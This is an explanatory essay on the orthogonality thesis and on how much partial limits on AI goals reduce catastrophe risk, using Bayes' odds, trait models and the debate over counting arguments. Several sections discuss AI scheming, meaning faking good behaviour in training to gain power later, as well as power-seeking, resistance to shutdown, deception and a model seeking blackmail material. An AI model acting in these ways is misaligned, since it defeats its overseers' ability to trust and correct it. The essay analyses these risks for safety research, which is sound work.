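# How much do partial limits on an AI's goals lower the risk of catastrophe?

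## What does it mean to say that an AI's goals are only partly independent of its intelligence?

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not good judgement about which ends are worth having.

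The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people, though it has no grudge against them. Bostrom's other examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever.

The orthogonality thesis matters mostly as a premise in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out that argument, which starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with most possible final goals have some reason to seek power because power helps with almost anything. Reaching the conclusion about catastrophe takes further premises, including the orthogonality thesis. Training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does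 not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be at all averse to power.

Critics have objected to the thesis on several grounds. Some of their objections, even if correct, show only that the goals of capable systems are somewhat limited. They don't establish how much such a limit lowers the probability of catastrophe, a question that is easy to overlook.

### Weak and strong forms

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim that an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence. In the weak form, some possible agent optimises for making paperclips, because that is a tractable goal. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to understand its own workings, because creating an intelligent agent to pursue the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

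The argument for the strong form uses a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offered a person a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. The person would need to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and which plan would produce a lot of them. These are ordinary factual questions, and nobody would forget to eat or do useful research while working on them. An agent that makes paperclips without payment faces the same questions, so it should be able to answer them about as well. The strong form would fail if such an agent could keep its goal only by being unable to notice how pointless paperclips are, because that inability would make it less intelligent than the paid person.

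Neither form covers every design. Arbital's own counterexample is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only have goals about its sensory input, such as a reward signal. Bostrom also allows exceptions to full independence in the paper that introduced the thesis. A very dim system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal could still be very hard in practice.

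### Possibility, correlation and prediction

"Orthogonal" was probably an unlucky choice of word, since many people with some statistics read it as "uncorrelated". That reading is one of three claims that tend to run together:

- The possibility claim: a highly intelligent agent with a bad final goal could exist.
- The no-correlation claim: among AI systems, knowing how intelligent one is tells you nothing about its goals.
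- The prediction claim: a given way of building AI will probably produce a system with a bad goal.

Bostrom's thesis and Arbital's weak form are claims about what is possible. The claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated is much bolder, and for current language models it looks false. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how similar the utilities of every pair of models were, across models of different sizes. Utilities are numerical scores for how much a model favours one outcome over another. The similarity rose substantially with scale. Among models with close scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the spread in utilities shrank as the scores went up. The paper's hypothesis is that this happens because large models learn from heavily overlapping data.

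This finding is compatible with the possibility claim, because two traits can correlate without always occurring together. Height and weight correlate in people, for example, but some tall people are thin. The finding also leaves the prediction claim open, since large models could come to resemble one another while converging on good goals, bad goals or a mixture. Learning more requires looking at how developers build the systems.

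*Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* uses an idea it credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the process orthogonality thesis. A process for building an AI is orthogonal if one part of it supplies intelligence, another part supplies goals, and developers can vary either a great deal without much affecting the other. Whether this holds depends on the design. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, fits easily, because flipping the sign of every outcome's score turns the same program into an expert at losing. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not fit, because its designers filled it with rules of thumb about chess that they would have to rewrite for any other objective. Ordinary machine learning also fits badly, because intelligence and goals come from the same data and the same objective, and an objective that is too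 simple never produces complex skills. For a language model that first learns from a huge body of text and then goes through reinforcement learning (training by reward), the post treats orthogonality as an open empirical question. Perhaps most of the capability comes from the text and most of the goals from the rewards.

If process orthogonality is false for the methods that matter, the post describes the implications as "not necessarily reassuring", because they depend on which goals the effective methods tend to produce. Its guess is that sufficiently rich environments and hard enough objectives will instil self-preservation, acquiring resources and gaining power as final goals, because agents with those goals perform better in training. If that guess is right, intelligence and goals are correlated in an alarming way.

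### Full and partial objections

A full objection to the orthogonality thesis is that all sufficiently capable minds end up with good values. If that were true, we would have little to fear from a superintelligence's goals. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines a version that the mathematician Olle Häggström put together from three philosophical positions: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. Dung replies that the link concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine writes flawless ethics papers and then turns everyone into paperclips,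 a defender of the link will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, so the link could hold without preventing the killing.

Partial objections are more modest and generally more plausible. Dung discusses one from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Moral sensitivity would then be hard to remove from a generally intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Railton does not conclude that a superintelligence must be moral. Dung observes that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if a superintelligence would very likely be moral, but that this likelihood would undercut the argument for existential risk. He does not think Railton's argument establishes such a likelihood, since a system can be excellent at answering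 moral questions and have no motive to act on the answers. But he leaves open the possibility that only some reward functions can teach a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, in which case broad competence would itself limit the goals a system can have.

A partial constraint is anything that makes some goals less likely in capable systems without settling which goal they have. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis implies such constraints, because it holds that an AI's goals are neither independent of its intelligence nor fully determined by it.

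Goal space is the set of final goals a system might have, together with a probability for each region of that set. The probabilities are essential because a list of conceivable goals doesn't include how likely each one is. This omission is one reason people doubt counting arguments, which infer that a system's actual goal is probably bad because most possible goals are bad.

The acceptable region of goal space is the set of goals that would not lead to catastrophe. Its size depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The region is larger for someone who means only human extinction than for someone who also includes a permanent loss of human control, or a future much poorer than it could have been. Its size also depends on how powerful the system is and how hard it pursues its goal. If slightly wrong values lead to outcomes of little value when an agent pursues them very hard (value fragility),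 the region is tiny for an all-powerful maximiser. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts much of that worry but replies that nobody needs to build such a maximiser, and that developers can instead aim for systems whose motives are safe at their actual level of capability, even if the same motives would be unsafe under extreme optimisation.

A comment under *Orthogonality is expensive* gives a clear example of a partial constraint. The commenter says that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie most current AI products, have "a more limited type of orthogonality", meaning that they are good at pursuing any goal a human would plausibly have. The commenter expects this to hold best before developers add reinforcement learning on outcomes. This constraint would exclude many alien goals but not conquest, which many humans have pursued.

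Proposed limits differ a good deal in what they remove. The table covers three, on the assumption that each holds without exception.

| Partial constraint | What it would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence: the agent's preferences fit together as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function | Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and goals that contradict themselves | Any consistent goal, including human welfare, paperclips and counting sand |
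| Humanlike concepts: the goal consists of concepts that people also use | Goals about categories that no human has or could easily learn | Kindness, obedience, wealth, revenge, winning, rule by one faction |
| Good behaviour in training: the goal leads the system to act acceptably wherever developers test and reward it | Goals that produce visible misbehaviour during training | Good goals, goals that match them only in the situations training covers, and bad goals that give a reason to behave well for the time being |

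None of the three constraints rules out the paperclip maximiser. Its preferences are consistent, and "paperclip" is clearly a human concept. As for its behaviour, Arbital points out that an intelligent paperclip maximiser can estimate how many more paperclips it would get by pretending to be nice for now. This does not make the paperclip maximiser likely, because a constraint can make a goal far less probable without ruling it out, and no developer is trying to produce this one.

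### A false thesis and a low risk

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) moves directly from the failure of the orthogonality thesis to a judgement about risk. He calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. An agent that tried to evaluate every option before acting would never finish, since even a 500-word answer using a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^2,000 possible versions. Workable intelligence therefore needs values to pick out what is relevant, and language models absorb theirs from human writing. Given the opening "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", since that is how people write. Heylighen concludes that the thesis does not apply to language models.

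Much of this could be right without the risk being low. A capable system needs some sense of what is relevant, but a bizarre goal can supply one. Arbital notes that physics is relevant to anyone who wants more paperclips. The point about human writing is stronger, because training on it makes language models more likely to have human values. That is a partial constraint, and possibly a large one. Heylighen overstates it when he treats plans for murder or the overthrow of elected governments as highly unlikely to occur in the training texts, given how much crime fiction and history there is. He also grants that safeguards can fail, and he describes how a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. His other main reason for confidence is that language models have no drives of their own, such as a drive to survive or dominate. That is a separate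 argument about risk, and it would be just as strong if the orthogonality thesis were true.

The orthogonality thesis could also be false in a way that makes the outlook worse than if it were true. In the discussion on Arbital's page, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, remarked that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news." If some goals can't be combined with great capability, he thinks human values are more likely to be among them than paperclips. The page attributes to him the possibility, though not as his main expectation, that developers can reliably supervise only goals about a system's own sensory data. Powerful systems could then pursue a reward signal but could not stably pursue human welfare.

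The thesis could also be true and the risk from bad goals still be small if competent designers succeed in giving a superintelligent agent exactly the goal they choose, which Bostrom allows might happen.

A partial constraint on an AI's goals lowers the probability of a bad goal only if it raises the share of probability that falls on acceptable ones. A constraint that rules out an enormous number of strange goals leaves the probability of a bad goal unchanged if it rules out acceptable goals in the same proportion.

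## How does ruling out some goals change the probability of a bad one?

Conditional probability gives an exact rule for how a constraint changes the odds of an acceptable goal. Call a goal bad if it lies outside the acceptable region, and write A for "the goal is acceptable", B for "the goal is bad" and C for "the goal satisfies the constraint". P(A | C) stands for the probability of A given C. It equals the probability that A and C are both true, which is P(A) × P(C | A), divided by the probability of C. The same holds for B, so:

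P(A | C) = P(A) × P(C | A) / P(C)

P(B | C) = P(B) × P(C | B) / P(C)

Dividing one line by the other gives:

P(A | C) / P(B | C) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(C | A) / P(C | B)]

The new odds of an acceptable goal equal the old odds times the constraint's likelihood ratio, which is the share of acceptable goals that satisfy the constraint divided by the share of bad goals that do. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* illustrates it with a medical test in which one patient in five is sick, so the odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. After a positive result, the odds are 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. A positive result would be just as informative if the test came back positive for 45% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones, because only the ratio matters.

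The share of goal space that survives the constraint, P(C), likewise cancels out of the calculation. A constraint that removes 99% of acceptable goals and 99% of bad ones shrinks goal space a hundredfold but leaves the risk unchanged, because its likelihood ratio is 1. The rule also covers constraints that make some goals less likely without excluding any, if we replace the share that satisfies the constraint with the share of probability that remains before rescaling.

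A likelihood ratio below 1 raises the risk. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* describes a constraint that might have this effect. It argues that a fixed devotion to something like paperclips is a handicap among AI systems that compete and improve themselves. A system with such a goal has to keep translating "paperclip" into its changing picture of the world, while rivals that value intelligence and keeping their options open don't. The essay says that this gives "no guarantee of human compatibility". Suppose, using figures that are not from the essay, that competition eliminated 90% of bad goals but 99% of acceptable ones, since caring about people is also a handicap in a ruthless contest. The likelihood ratio would be the 1% of acceptable goals that remained divided by the 10% of bad goals that remained, or 0.1. If 30% of goals had been acceptable, the chance of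 a bad one would rise from 70% to about 96%, even though the constraint had eliminated about 93% of all goals, including most of the paperclip maximisers.

### One constraint, three starting points

A very optimistic example is a constraint that removes 90% of bad goals and no acceptable ones. It keeps 100% of acceptable goals and 10% of bad ones, so its likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 10%, or 10. How much it helps depends on the share of goals that were acceptable before the constraint applied. Nobody has measured that share, so the shares below only illustrate the rule.

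| Acceptable share at the start | Chance of a bad goal before | Chance of a bad goal after | Likelihood ratio needed to get the chance down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | about 19% | 21 |
| 1% | 99% | about 91% | 891 |
| One in a billion | 99.9999999% | 99.999999% | about 9 billion |

The constraint multiplies the odds of an acceptable goal by ten. If 30% of the possible goals are acceptable at the start, the odds go from 30:70 to 300:70, and the probability of a bad goal falls from 70% to about 19%. If 1% are acceptable, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99. Acceptable goals become about nine times as common, but the probability of a bad goal only falls from 99% to about 91%. If one in a billion is acceptable, the probability of a bad goal falls by about nine parts in a billion.

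Strong evidence for something unlikely can still leave it unlikely. People overlook this with tests for rare conditions, and the 1% result can feel wrong for the same reason, because removing nine in ten bad goals sounds as if it should remove most of the risk. In the University of Dundee's *Doping posterior odds*, 2% of athletes are doping and a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 19, which is strong evidence. The odds of doping after a positive result are 19 to 49, a 28% chance, so the athlete is still probably clean.

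In every row of the table, a constraint with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds of an acceptable goal by a little over three doublings. In the bottom row, where the odds start at one in a billion, it takes about thirty doublings to reach even odds. The same constraint leaves much less risk when most goals are already acceptable. If only 1% of goals were bad, it would cut the risk to about 0.1%.

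Real constraints are likely to rule out some acceptable goals too. If this one removed half of them, its ratio would drop to 5. With acceptable goals starting at a 30% share, the chance of a bad goal would then be about 32% instead of 19%.

Constraints can also overlap. Two constraints with a ratio of 10 each give a combined ratio of 100 only if the second removes 90% of the bad goals that got past the first and spares the acceptable ones. If 1% of goals were acceptable at the start, that would lower the risk to about 50%. If the second constraint removes only goals that the first has already removed, the risk stays at 91%. Adding up several reasons for thinking AI goals are limited could therefore overstate the reduction in risk, because goals that are incoherent, alien and visibly harmful in training could be largely the same goals.

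### Uncertainty about the starting share

People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about the starting share by many orders of magnitude, and a reasonable person might be unsure who is right. Suppose someone thinks shares of 30% and one in a billion are equally likely. Before the constraint, their estimate of the chance of a bad goal is 85%, the average of 70% and almost 100%. After a constraint with a ratio of 10, it falls to about 59%, the average of 19% and almost 100%.

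The whole fall of roughly 26 percentage points comes from the possibility that the share was 30%. If the constraint removed 99.9% of bad goals instead of 90%, the overall risk would still be about 50%, because this person gives 50% credence to the one-in-a-billion case. To get lower, they would need either an enormously stronger constraint or a reason to doubt the pessimistic starting share.

Averaging the two shares first, which gives 15%, and then applying the rule once gives a risk of 36%, which is much too optimistic here. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes a similar error in arguments about alien life. In its toy example, the chance of intelligent life arising at a given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion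 per star, so the probability that a galaxy of 100 billion stars has no civilisations is about 4 × 10^-44. When the factors are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average chance per star is the same either way, but the probability of an empty galaxy is not proportional to that chance, so a single best guess gives a badly wrong answer. Averaging the shares fails for the same reason, because the risk that remains after a constraint is not proportional to the starting share.

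The 36% figure would be correct if the constraint were a test that a particular system could have failed. The 59% figure treats the constraint as a general fact about capable systems, such as "all of them have coherent goals", and assumes this fact is equally likely to be true whichever starting share is right. Learning it then gives no reason to shift credence between the two shares. With a test, however, the chance of passing depends on the share. If the share is 30%, a system passes with probability 37% (all of the 30% with acceptable goals, plus a tenth of the other 70%). If the share is one in a billion, it passes with probability 10%. A pass therefore raises credence in the 30% share from 50% to about 79%, which brings the overall risk down to 36%.

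### Twenty traits at once

A share as small as one in a billion usually comes from thinking that a goal has many parts and that all of them have to be right. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, compared this to dialing a phone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone who is 90% similar to the person they wanted.

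Suppose a goal has 20 independent traits, each equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and the goal is acceptable only if every trait falls in the acceptable tenth of its range. The probability that the goal is acceptable is 0.1^20, or 10^-20. Now suppose a constraint halves every range without removing any of the acceptable tenth. Each trait then has a one-in-five chance of being acceptable instead of one in ten, and the probability that the whole goal is acceptable rises to 0.2^20, or about 10^-14.

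Halving 20 ranges removes more than 99.9999% of goal space, all of it bad, which makes a good goal about a million times more likely. But the probability of a good goal has only risen from 10^-20 to about 10^-14, so a bad goal is still almost certain. Reaching even odds would take about 66 doublings, and these halvings provide only 20.

If one underlying factor instead sets all 20 traits, they are either all right or all wrong. The acceptable share then starts at 10%, and halving the range of that factor raises it to 20%, so the chance of a bad goal falls from 90% to 80%. This constraint has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25, against about a million when the traits are independent, yet it lowers the risk far more.

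This analysis assumes that the traits are independent, that a sharp boundary separates acceptable goals from bad ones, and that the probabilities are known.

### Do the traits vary independently?

The most careful formal argument of the many-parts kind relies heavily on independence. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer with preferences over outcomes and a very capable AI that maximises a proxy for those preferences. They prove a lower bound on how many bits of information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if the AI is to avoid catastrophe. The bound is a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, divided by the chance that the AI can bring about a given outcome. This chance matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to cover a long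 list of safe alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the list needs around a million entries.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an AI that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about an almost identical one. They acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes form clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and the values of different clusters are independent. They argue that clustering barely helps, at least in a deterministic world where similar outcomes are equally easy to reach.

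The result depends heavily on that last condition, which means that the AI can reach either every outcome in a cluster or none of them. Suppose instead that a cluster contains a million outcomes and the AI has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each one. It could then reach at least one of them about 63% of the time. If no cluster were easier to reach than that one, the factor of a million would shrink to about 1.6. The theorem is correct given its premises, but how many bits a real designer needs depends on how far knowledge of some outcomes applies to others.

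Some evidence suggests that good traits go together in current language models. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction, using 904 scenarios that put the models under pressure. The single underlying score that best accounted for the variation between models explained 60.2% of it, and the next best explained 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. If the 20 traits were correlated in this way, the calculation that treats them as independent would be far too pessimistic.

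This result may not carry over to goal space. The sample has fewer models than behaviours, and Petrova and Burden note that the pattern could come from developers training for all of these behaviours together. The general score also correlates with capability (0.72 across 19 models), so part of it may be skill at recognising what a good answer looks like. Finally, the tests measure behaviour rather than final goals.

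Self-preservation was the one behaviour that did not fit the pattern, and it had a weak negative relationship with the general score. This exception is unfortunate, since one of the main worries about AI is that a system will resist shutdown. A single independent trait noticeably changes the arithmetic. If one factor sets 19 of the 20 traits and the last varies separately, the acceptable share starts at 1%, and halving both ranges raises it to 4%.

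Models whose training has gone wrong are more relevant to this question. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 such datasets and measured the change in eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. The usual single misalignment rate correlated well with the average size of the change (0.84), but it left about 40% of the variance in the models' profiles across the eight behaviours unexplained. Among pairs of trained models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible rate. In those pairs, deception was most often the behaviour with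 the largest difference.

Both studies suggest that bad traits are partly correlated, at least in current models, so treating 20 traits as independent would be wrong. But neither study supports assuming that the traits always occur together, and the exceptions include self-preservation and deception, which could matter a great deal in a powerful system.

### Is the boundary sharp, and are the probabilities known?

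The 20-trait example also assumes that a single wrong trait is fatal. MIRI defends something close to this for an AI that shapes the whole future, calling success "more like a satisficing threshold" than a series of 10% improvements. The result depends heavily on where that threshold lies. If the traits are independent and any 10 of the 20 are enough, the share of acceptable goals starts at about seven in a million, and halving each trait's range raises it to about 2.6 in a thousand. If any 5 are enough, the share rises from about 4% to about 37%. The same constraint that barely helps when all 20 traits must be right then cuts the risk from about 96% to about 63%.

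Guessing a phone number shows how much the size of a constraint matters, even when the boundary between right and wrong is perfectly sharp. A random guess at a ten-digit number is right one time in ten billion. Knowing five of the digits raises the chance to one in 100,000, and knowing nine raises it to one in ten. Learning more digits helps little until almost all of them are known, and then it helps a lot.

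Finally, the example treats the probabilities as known, but "a tenth of the range" is an invented figure. If each trait were acceptable across nine-tenths of its range, the acceptable share would be about 12%, even with all 20 traits independent and required. Uncertainty about whether the traits are independent matters even more. Someone who is 90% sure that they are, and gives 10% credence to a single factor that sets them all, should put the acceptable share at about 1%, because the single factor contributes 10% of 10% and the independent case adds only about 10^-20. Halving the ranges raises their figure to 2%. Almost all of that probability comes from the model they think is probably wrong, so a share like 10^-20 is believable only for someone who is almost completely certain of independence. It also requires that probabilities over possible goals be meaningful, which critics of counting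 arguments dispute.

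## Can possible goals be counted at all?

A claim such as "one goal in a billion is acceptable" assumes some way of counting goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so the acceptable fraction depends on how much weight each kind gets. Mathematicians call such an assignment of weights a measure, and reasonable people can choose very different ones.

The best-known counting argument about AI concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training to get power later. Joe Carlsmith sets it out in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer has to want gold coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself to score well. A schemer could want almost anything that power would help it get later, because any such goal gives it a reason to collect coins for now. In that sense, more of the possible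 models that score well are schemers than non-schemers.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to get a prediction from this. Under the strict counting argument, training is equally likely to produce any of the individual models that score well, so it most likely produces a schemer. The looser, hazy counting argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them all.

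Carlsmith relies on the hazy version, though he calls it "unprincipled and informal". He doubts the strict version because training might favour one whole class of models. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where he ate. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. If we don't know what he likes, we might spread our guesses over types of food instead of over restaurants. Carlsmith still thinks the count has some relevance. He gives little weight to the idea that a model behaves well because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, since that requires one very particular goal, whereas many goals lead to scheming.

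### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows what can go wrong with equal weights. Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle with all three corners on the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to work it out:

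- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at right angles. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
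- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in a smaller circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

All of these calculations are valid, but one spreads the probability evenly over endpoints, another over distances from the centre, and the third over midpoints. The question has an exact answer that anyone can check only once someone says how to draw the chord. For example, a person who spins a pointer twice to choose the endpoints will get a long chord about a third of the time.

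"A random goal" has the same problem. Suppose an AI's goal must be helping people, making paperclips or making staples. If we give each goal equal weight, the probability that the AI wants to help people is 1/3. If we instead give equal weight to caring about people and caring about office supplies, the probability is 1/2. If we count making small paperclips and making large ones as separate goals, and weight all four goals equally, it is 1/4. All three answers use the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them but doesn't specify what counts as one possibility.

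Some answers are still better than others. If every sensible way of counting put the share of acceptable goals below one in a million, we could be pessimistic without agreeing on which way was right. Much of the dispute is about whether every sensible way gives such a small share, and whether it would matter if it did.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

A neural network overfits when it learns its training examples but not the pattern behind them, so it fails on new ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that the strict counting argument works just as well for overfitting as for scheming. A network that generalises has to do something fairly specific on new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, and by the logic of the counting argument, training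 should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 pairs. The number of assignments that get all 992 right still has about 430 million digits, and one picked at random from these would get each new sum right with probability 1 in 19,999. But the network learned to add numbers it had not seen. Wider networks can represent even more functions that fail on new examples, yet they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

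Bad networks exist, so their absence can't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. They were often close to good networks in parameter space, the space of all possible settings of a network's internal numbers.

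Belrose and Pope conclude that indifference reasoning is invalid in general and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith's estimate in *Scheming AIs* is about 25%, for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has trained on long real-world tasks. The estimates are very far apart, though they cover somewhat different systems.

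The overfitting example is a convincing reason to reject equal weights on functions (complete lists of what a network would do with every input), but it doesn't come close to justifying the 0.1% estimate. Carlsmith replies by returning to the example of Bob. Suppose the town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf. Counting leisure venues would have misled us about his afternoon, but we would still know very little about where he eats. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

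An overfitted network does badly on new test questions, but a capable schemer gets them right, because wrong answers would put its plans at risk. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay notes that once a system is able to scheme, any goal is compatible with good training performance. Doing well on new questions therefore can't show whether such a system's goals are good or bad.

Some critics agree with Belrose and Pope that counting arguments are invalid but draw a narrower conclusion. They reject the arguments as a reason to expect scheming from models that developers pretrain on text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. They leave open what happens when developers deliberately train a system to pursue goals on its own, which is one of their worries.

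### Are goals the right thing to count?

Belrose and Pope also question whether we should assign probabilities to goals directly. The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to defend the principle of indifference by limiting it to variables that explain other variables. An AI's goal might be such a variable if the AI stored it in a separate slot and had general-purpose machinery for pursuing whatever goal was there. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, since networks usually perform better when developers train all their parts together for the task. In their view, an AI learns many habits, each triggered by different situations, and its "goal" is just a convenient summary of them.

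Carlsmith objects that explicit goals do seem to explain some human behaviour, such as when someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to be there. Future AI systems that plan in this way could have goals in the same sense. Even if Belrose and Pope are right, we would still need probabilities for patterns of behaviour, including dangerous ones, and there is no neutral way to count those either.

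### Counting programs instead

Several defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count programs, or settings of a network's parameters, rather than functions. This makes a large difference because many programs can compute the same function.

In the addition problem, suppose that every program is exactly 20,000 bits long and that the ordinary rule for addition takes up 1,000 bits. The other 19,000 can be junk that the program never reads, so there are 2^19,000 programs of this kind. A program that stores the 992 training sums one by one needs about 14,000 bits for them, which leaves only 6,000 bits free. Programs that use the rule therefore outnumber those that store the sums by a factor of about 2^13,000, so counting programs correctly predicts generalisation.

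It also turns counting into a preference for simplicity, since every extra bit that a function requires halves the number of programs that compute it. The commenter on scheming calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", and thinks that both still favour bad goals, because a program that takes its goal from whatever bits happen to come next is shorter than one that spells out helpfulness. But this ignores how long programs take to run. A schemer needs extra computation to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and real networks can do only a limited amount at each step. The commenter accepts that this counts against scheming, though possibly by very little. Carlsmith considers it plausible that training would make substantial trade-offs to avoid the extra computation, and describes this as an important source of hope.

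### Simple in which language?

A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is, usually halving the probability for each extra bit. The length depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the choice of machine as a major open question with no answer in sight.

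The choice of language can greatly change the probability of a goal. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because a program in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it. When we predict a sequence of data, a poor choice of language therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes. But a difference of 1,000 bits changes the weight of a goal by a factor of 2^1,000.

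The problem is easy to construct from any programming language. In a modified version of the language, the one-bit program "0" means "maximise human welfare", and a "1" followed by any old program means whatever that program meant before. The new language can still express everything the old one could, and no program has become more than one bit longer. Yet human welfare now has at least half of all the probability. The same method could instead give that share to maximising paperclips.

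The new language has a definition of human welfare hidden inside it, so a reader could reasonably object that this is cheating. In practice, most people would agree that some languages look more contrived than others. But anyone who claims that most simple goals are bad still needs a standard for which languages are natural, and the mathematics of simplicity doesn't provide one.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of prior can do lasting damage. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable way of behaving, they construct a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. This prior makes it very likely that the first deviation will bring zero reward for ever. AIXI doesn't deviate unless it already expects very little reward, so it never finds out that this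 belief is false. The result concerns an agent's beliefs, not its goals, but it shows that more experience does not always correct a bad prior.

In the debate over their essay, Belrose wrote that the relevant bias is the one real neural networks have, and that the essay did not mean this abstract kind of simplicity. Researchers can at least measure the bias of real networks. Developers draw a network's initial parameters at random from a known distribution, so "a random network" has a definite meaning. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to estimate the probability that a network drawn from this distribution behaves almost exactly like a given one. They found that this probability was lower for a poisoned image classifier than for a normal one, as we would expect if functions that generalise take up more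 of parameter space.

Their result fits what they call the volume hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find the kinds of successful network that fill the most space. They think the strongest version, in which training samples networks in exact proportion to space and performance, is probably false. The accuracy of their estimates is also unclear. Their method compares behaviour on a set of inputs, so it doesn't measure how much space networks with acceptable goals fill.

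### Does nearly every weighting make good goals rare?

A defender of counting arguments, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, accepts that some measure is always necessary but argues that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable one. To make friendly goals common, the commenter says, someone would have to build a lot of specific information about human values into the weights.

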